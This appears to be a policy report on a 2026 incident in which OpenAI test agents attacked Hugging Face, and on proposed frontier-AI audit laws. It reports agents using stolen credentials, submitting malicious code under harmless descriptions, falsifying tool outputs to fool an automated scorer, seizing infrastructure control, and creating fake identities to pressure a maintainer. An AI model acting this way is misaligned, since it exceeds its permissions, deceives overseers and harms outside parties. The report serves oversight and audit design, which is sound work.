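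The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never found the message board. But of 533 agents already active on it when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks on Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the message board. The agents' written reasoning shows that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they expected to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not switched on that check. Hiding the answers better could address the motive OpenAI describes, but it would do little to stop agents from trying to deceive the scorer.

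Both reports agree that impossible tasks contributed. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of the test. OpenAI found that these tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. It also found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join in. Evaluators could reduce the risk by removing tasks with no legitimate solution, though they may not always know which ones these are.

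Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to rely on AI agents to search and summarise them. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The work used about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI, and the investigators warned that their dependence on AI could weaken the investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

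The AI analysts produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh.

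Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but could not rule it out. Using another company's model as well might have exposed some of these errors, but OpenAI would have had to share confidential transcripts with a competitor's system.

### False entries in the logs

At least 96 of the transcripts, or more than 7%, contained falsified tool outputs, so parts of them did not show what the agent had really done. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the AI search missed several cases the investigators already knew about. All the cases the investigators found were small tests that were easy to recognise. When the agents' written reasoning discussed tampering, it was always about fooling the automated scorer and never about fooling people.

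OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This appears to contradict the investigators. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after the system had recorded it. A complete, unedited log of what a tool returned can still be misleading if the agent has interfered with the tool.

An auditor who relies on logs therefore has to establish that nobody has edited them and that the entries were true to begin with. Storing logs where agents cannot reach them protects only against editing. To check that the entries are true, an auditor needs separate records that the agents cannot control, such as network traffic or the logs of the company they attacked. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face analyzed the attack and counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. An auditor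 could check whether each of these also appears in OpenAI's transcripts.

Reading a sample of logs is unlikely to be enough. If 96 of 1,300 transcripts contain a false entry, a random sample of 50 has about a 98% chance of including at least one. But a reader would still have to spot the false entry, which may be a single line among millions of tokens. The false entries in July were obvious tests, and an agent trying to hide something would presumably make them harder to find. Investigators could plant false entries of varying subtlety in copies of the transcripts and measure how many their search finds.

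The written reasoning seems to have been more reliable than the tool outputs in this case. The agents made little effort to manipulate it, even though a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read it. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that the models may have learned that they didn't need to, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. If so, the evidence most useful to the investigators depends on a training practice that a developer could change.

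### What the inquiry could not examine

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. That period excluded the first message boards in May and the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

The agreement also ruled out several important questions. The investigators could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised other systems, or whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned remedies were adequate. They could not ask how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

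The inquiry therefore could not test METR's June judgement about OpenAI's monitoring. Most of the evidence on that comes from OpenAI's own report. METR would be a poor choice to examine the judgement, because it would be reviewing its own work.

In late July, METR had proposed much broader investigations of serious incidents, in which outside researchers could run all the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR thought a full investigation might take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators got interviews and most of the relevant transcripts, but they could not run the research model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. OpenAI says that training had rewarded some of the models for cheating and for communicating through improvised channels, but no outsider has published a check of that explanation.

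Critics found fault with both OpenAI's report and the terms of the outside inquiry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, praises the outside report but finds OpenAI's disappointing. He says it left the most important questions mostly unanswered and lacked reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. Other critics objected that three people were too few, that the scope was too narrow, and that a report shouldn't be called independent if the company under investigation can edit it. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It also limited the public version to thirty verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred.

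Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. But they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, and they say that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. They also say OpenAI answered their questions openly and kept supplying data when they asked for more.

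This is a good defence of the investigators' answers to the seven questions. OpenAI could have ended the inquiry after two days, and it let them publish a more alarming account than its own. But the defence does not answer the objection about scope. OpenAI helped choose the questions. Most of those it agreed to were about the agents' behaviour, and questions about its safeguards and its response were off limits.

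### Who noticed each incident

The Hugging Face attack was one of several incidents disclosed in 2026 in which AI agents affected people or systems outside a test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one that began during its own cybersecurity tests in July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

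TechFeed reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, across six runs, in which its models had reached real organisations' systems. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) cover similar incidents at Meta and Google.

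| Incident | Developer of the models | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | The victim, although OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs |
| Unauthorised actions during AISI's tests | Anthropic and OpenAI | The outside evaluator, or possibly the maintainer who refused the code |
| Access to three organisations' systems | Anthropic | Apparently the company, when it reviewed past tests |
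| Takeover of a German-language wiki | OpenAI | Not established |
| Break-in at another company | Meta | Not established |
| Break-ins at three companies | Google | Not established |

Six cases, with the first observer unknown in half of them, are too few to estimate how often companies catch their own agents. The table may also overrepresent victims. A victim can make an attack public without the developer's consent, but a developer that notices an incident first may be able to keep it quiet, as the long delay over the wiki suggests.

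The cases show that a leading developer can fail to notice its own agents attacking another company, and that outside evaluators can notice such behaviour, though not necessarily through the test itself. AISI discovered its incident through general security monitoring. It had no system for monitoring the agents during the test, but has since said it will introduce one. Evaluators can also contribute to the danger. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, and the environment in Anthropic's tests, run by the evaluator Irregular, had an unintended internet connection.

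Anthropic's review also shows why auditors may need to search all of a company's records. Only six of the 141,006 runs were relevant, so an auditor who picked 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to examine about 55,000 runs. A search on that scale would probably require AI, so an auditor would face the same problem as OpenAI's investigators.

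METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Its *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If every log also recorded who noticed each incident, how long that took and what happened to earlier warnings, auditors could begin to compare how well developers monitor their agents. They would still need a way to find the incidents that companies missed or left out.

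## Writing an audit requirement for frontier developers

All outside reviews of frontier developers so far have been voluntary. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would go further. California and Virginia have instead begun by considering who is fit to be an auditor.

### What Illinois will require

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden. Its audit requirement covers any company that has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

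Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, such a company must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The framework must cover the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its security and its internal use of models. The Act does not set those thresholds or specify which safeguards are enough.

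Each year the developer must hire an auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that contains these duties. The auditor also explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. Because that section requires the developer to follow its own framework, the auditor checks the developer against its own promises as well as the law.

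The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all "materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a justification for the redactions. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The Act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests. Lawmakers apparently expected officials to hold unredacted copies sometimes, but the Act does not clearly entitle them to one.

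Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the company's own framework.

### Whether the audit would reveal a dangerous capability

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to ask each new model 50 questions about biological weapons and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 40 correctly. A model answers 30 correctly, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test and followed its rule. The developer passes even if better prompting would have raised the score to 45.

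The Act does not require the auditor to test the model. An auditor could argue that "materials" include access to the model, but the developer could reply that documents are enough to check whether it followed a written procedure.

The same section bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This less obvious clause gives the auditor a better chance of uncovering a danger, because checking compliance with the whole section requires comparing the company's public claims with its internal evidence, much as METR did with Anthropic's public and private risk reports. If the company's own tests showed that a model could help build a weapon and the company publicly said it could not, the auditor should notice.

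An Illinois audit could therefore reveal a dangerous capability that the developer has found and concealed or mishandled, but it would probably miss one that nobody at the company has found.

The audit may also come too late. Developers often replace a model within months, so a yearly audit could cover several generations of models. The Act does not require an audit before a release or set a deadline for the auditor to finish.

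The penalties also give a company a reason to promise less, because the state can fine it for breaking a framework it wrote itself. It is easier to prove that a developer skipped a 50-question test than that it failed to do "appropriate testing". A developer that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. This may discourage it from weakening a specific promise, but it doesn't address a framework that was vague from the start.

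### A federal bill that would judge the safeguards themselves

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would address this weakness for the largest developers. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, 2026).

The bill would require two kinds of audit. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Department of Commerce. This verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally. King, a research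 fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the compliance audit to checking that a student's essay answers the question, and the verifier's work to judging the essay's arguments.

The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of a catastrophe. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $300 billion and it has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. If the true chance is 5%, the expected loss is $500 billion and it fails. Such estimates are hard to check against experience, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. The test also lets a developer justify a higher risk by predicting larger benefits.

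Even so, a verifier who must judge adequacy would have to consider whether the 50 biology questions were any good, an issue an Illinois auditor can ignore.

### The choices compared

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two new laws on 9 September 2026. Under the first, the text of which is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), by January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designating expert verifiers. The law explicitly does not require any developer to hire one. The second, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and from then on bans unregistered auditors from checking compliance with state law.

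Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study auditor licensing and recommend a law, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord in September made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The last column below covers the commitments that the White House attached dates to in December.

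| Design choice | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act, largest developers | California's two laws | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations; over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | No developer has to undergo an audit | The six signatories |
| Who appoints and pays | The developer | The developer, choosing among licensed verifiers | The client | The developer |
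| Minimum access | Materials reasonably necessary | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | None set | None listed |
| Criteria | The Act and the developer's framework | Whether safeguards are adequate | State law | The company's own standards |
| Publication | Redacted report | Redacted report; officials can review redactions | The client receives the report | None listed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, under an earlier law | None listed |
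| Checks on auditors | No registration or inspection | Licence and repeat assessments | Register from 2029 and optional state designation | None listed |
| Power to act | Fines | Fines and emergency suspension | Removal of auditors from the register | Review by a board committee |

### Coverage, appointment and payment

Illinois and the federal bill avoid the self-classification that makes New York's hiring law so hard to enforce, because revenue and computing power do not depend on how a company describes its product. Illinois will also publish a list of developers registered under the Act. However, computing power is harder for outsiders to check than revenue, and a developer might build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

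King points out that the federal bill lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though better methods may produce the same capabilities with less computing. A research company could also spend well over $10 billion before earning much revenue, and so avoid the verifier requirement. King would apply the requirement to companies with either high revenue or high spending.

All these arrangements let the client choose its auditor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, which removes the most direct incentive for a favourable report, but auditors may still favour the client in the hope of being hired again. None of the arrangements uses Gujarat's random assignment and central payment of auditors.

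King expects competition to reward good verifiers, since no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But developers may see a thorough verifier as slow and prefer one that is quick and cheap because it is lenient. The threat of losing a licence would deter leniency only if the government could tell lenient verifiers from efficient ones.

### Access and criteria

The federal bill would give a verifier an explicit right to interview staff and examine systems, which would help it find problems that documents leave out. The bill would also require security restrictions to be narrowly tailored and the verifier to report any material limit on its access. An Illinois auditor has to describe the information it reviewed but not what the company withheld.

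Unlike the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, neither text sets a minimum testing time, so a verifier could have the right to see the company's systems but too little time to examine them.

The federal bill would also require officials to set minimum standards for every developer's framework, which would limit how vague a framework could be. Verifiers would propose their own tests and methods when they applied for a licence. This would let the methods change as models do, but developers could look for the verifier with the easiest tests.

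Under the White House accord, companies must hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, but they have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls, according to Stan. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. If the auditors help write the standards, they will later be checking their own work.

### Publication

The publication requirement in Illinois addresses a failure in New York, where employers could pay for an audit and then keep a bad result private. But the developer still controls the redactions, and the attorney general, who would have to prove a violation, may see no more of the report than the public does.

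The federal bill is stronger here. The verifier must send its full report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate changes to the final text before the government sees it. Officials who think a redaction is too broad can ask the department to read the original and rule on the redaction within 30 days. No government official settles redaction disputes for the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI.

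The verifier would report at least every six months. If it concluded that new information had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to issue a correction. This should reduce the time people rely on an outdated report, provided the verifier keeps monitoring between reports.

### Incident reports

An incident may show that an auditor missed something, and an auditor can look for incidents that the company did not report. But the Illinois audit covers only the section on frameworks and transparency, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident.

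Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. They have 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also allows 72 hours, Skadden notes, while California allows 15 days.

The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI could have argued that agents trying to fool an automated scorer did not meet that standard.

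The federal bill counts any loss of control, even without an injury. It would probably have covered the attack, although it does not define "loss of control" and OpenAI might have disputed that too.

Neither deadline helps if the company doesn't notice the incident. After the Hugging Face attack, the 72 hours would arguably have started only when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Both texts also let members of the public report incidents, so a victim could alert the government first. Hugging Face could have reported the attack without knowing whose agents were involved.

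### Checks on auditors and power to act

California's register would let people report misconduct by auditors, and the state could remove those who break the rules. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client while working on its audit, but the official summary mentions no waiting period afterwards. Licensed accountants can qualify for an exemption from some of the independence and reporting rules, and the state's accountancy board then investigates complaints against them.

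A register can exclude unqualified or dishonest auditors, but it cannot show how often those it admits miss a defect. A state could estimate this by testing applicants on models with and without planted dangerous behaviours, then publishing each applicant's detection and false-alarm rates. Even imperfect results would be better evidence of skill than an applicant's qualifications.

The federal bill comes closer to checking results. Officials could order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, a little like the repeat readings in Gujarat. The department would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A verifier could therefore protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would raise the false-alarm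 rate and might make the serious findings harder to notice.

The licence would matter a great deal because the bill shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but verifiers would not be liable to victims for carelessness.

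A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Fines could also grow much larger than in Illinois because each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a 90-day violation could cost $90 million.

The bill still leaves a gap when safeguards are inadequate but catastrophe is not imminent. A developer that receives a critical report must say what it intends to do, and the verifier must say whether that is enough. But the bill leaves the rules on when a developer must take corrective action to later regulations. Unless those regulations are strong, a company could disagree with its verifier and keep using its model, much as Upstart did when its monitor recommended a fairer one.

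### Objections from developers and others

Developers reasonably worry that an audit report could help a competitor or an attacker. That is a reason to restrict what the public sees, but a weaker reason to withhold the report from the regulator. The regulator can protect confidential documents, although every extra copy creates some risk of a leak.

Cost is a less convincing objection for the companies these laws cover. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit would cost the smallest developer covered in Illinois about 0.1% of its revenue, though staff time and delayed releases could cost more. Desai's concern that expensive standards would shut out smaller developers applies mainly to rules that cover more than frontier developers. Governments also need money to supervise auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the state's cost at $5 million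 to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill.

The developers' best argument against an audit requirement is the shortage of standards. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist for judging catastrophic risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes a federal framework proposed by OpenAI for relying on audit methods that nobody has developed yet. According to Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of AB 1405 premature for the same reason and warned that a register without clear standards would create distrust.

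This is a good reason to limit what auditors certify but not to delay audits, because an auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether its public claims match its internal evidence. California is sensible to write criteria first, but Illinois's audits begin a year before California's register has to open, so the first auditors may have little official guidance.

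Safety advocates argue that the alternative is letting companies assess themselves. At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act and that a few companies could otherwise push the costs onto ordinary people, the Daily Herald reports. Some advocates also support the federal bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had criticised an earlier draft, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King.

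OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support is not strong evidence of how strict the audits would be. The bill would also override new state rules on frontier audits and incident reports, so large developers would not have to satisfy several states at once. If Congress later weakened the audits but kept the override, states would have less room to fill the gap.

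Others fear that audits will mainly serve as public relations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House's terms as instructions for companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for a general endorsement. PwC's clean opinion on Facebook's privacy controls shows how misleading such a report can be.

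Under California's SB 813, an audit done to a state-recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, though it does not settle the case. A developer could use a clean report to argue that it had been careful. That argument would be fair if the auditor had examined the danger that caused the harm, but misleading if the auditor had only checked that the company followed a weak framework. The auditor should therefore state prominently in the report whether it tested the model and which risks it did not examine.

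Skadden suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois requirement begins, so that they can fix problems early. If developers do this, the law may improve their practices before 2028. But the Act does not require them to publish the results of a trial audit, so outsiders may never learn them.
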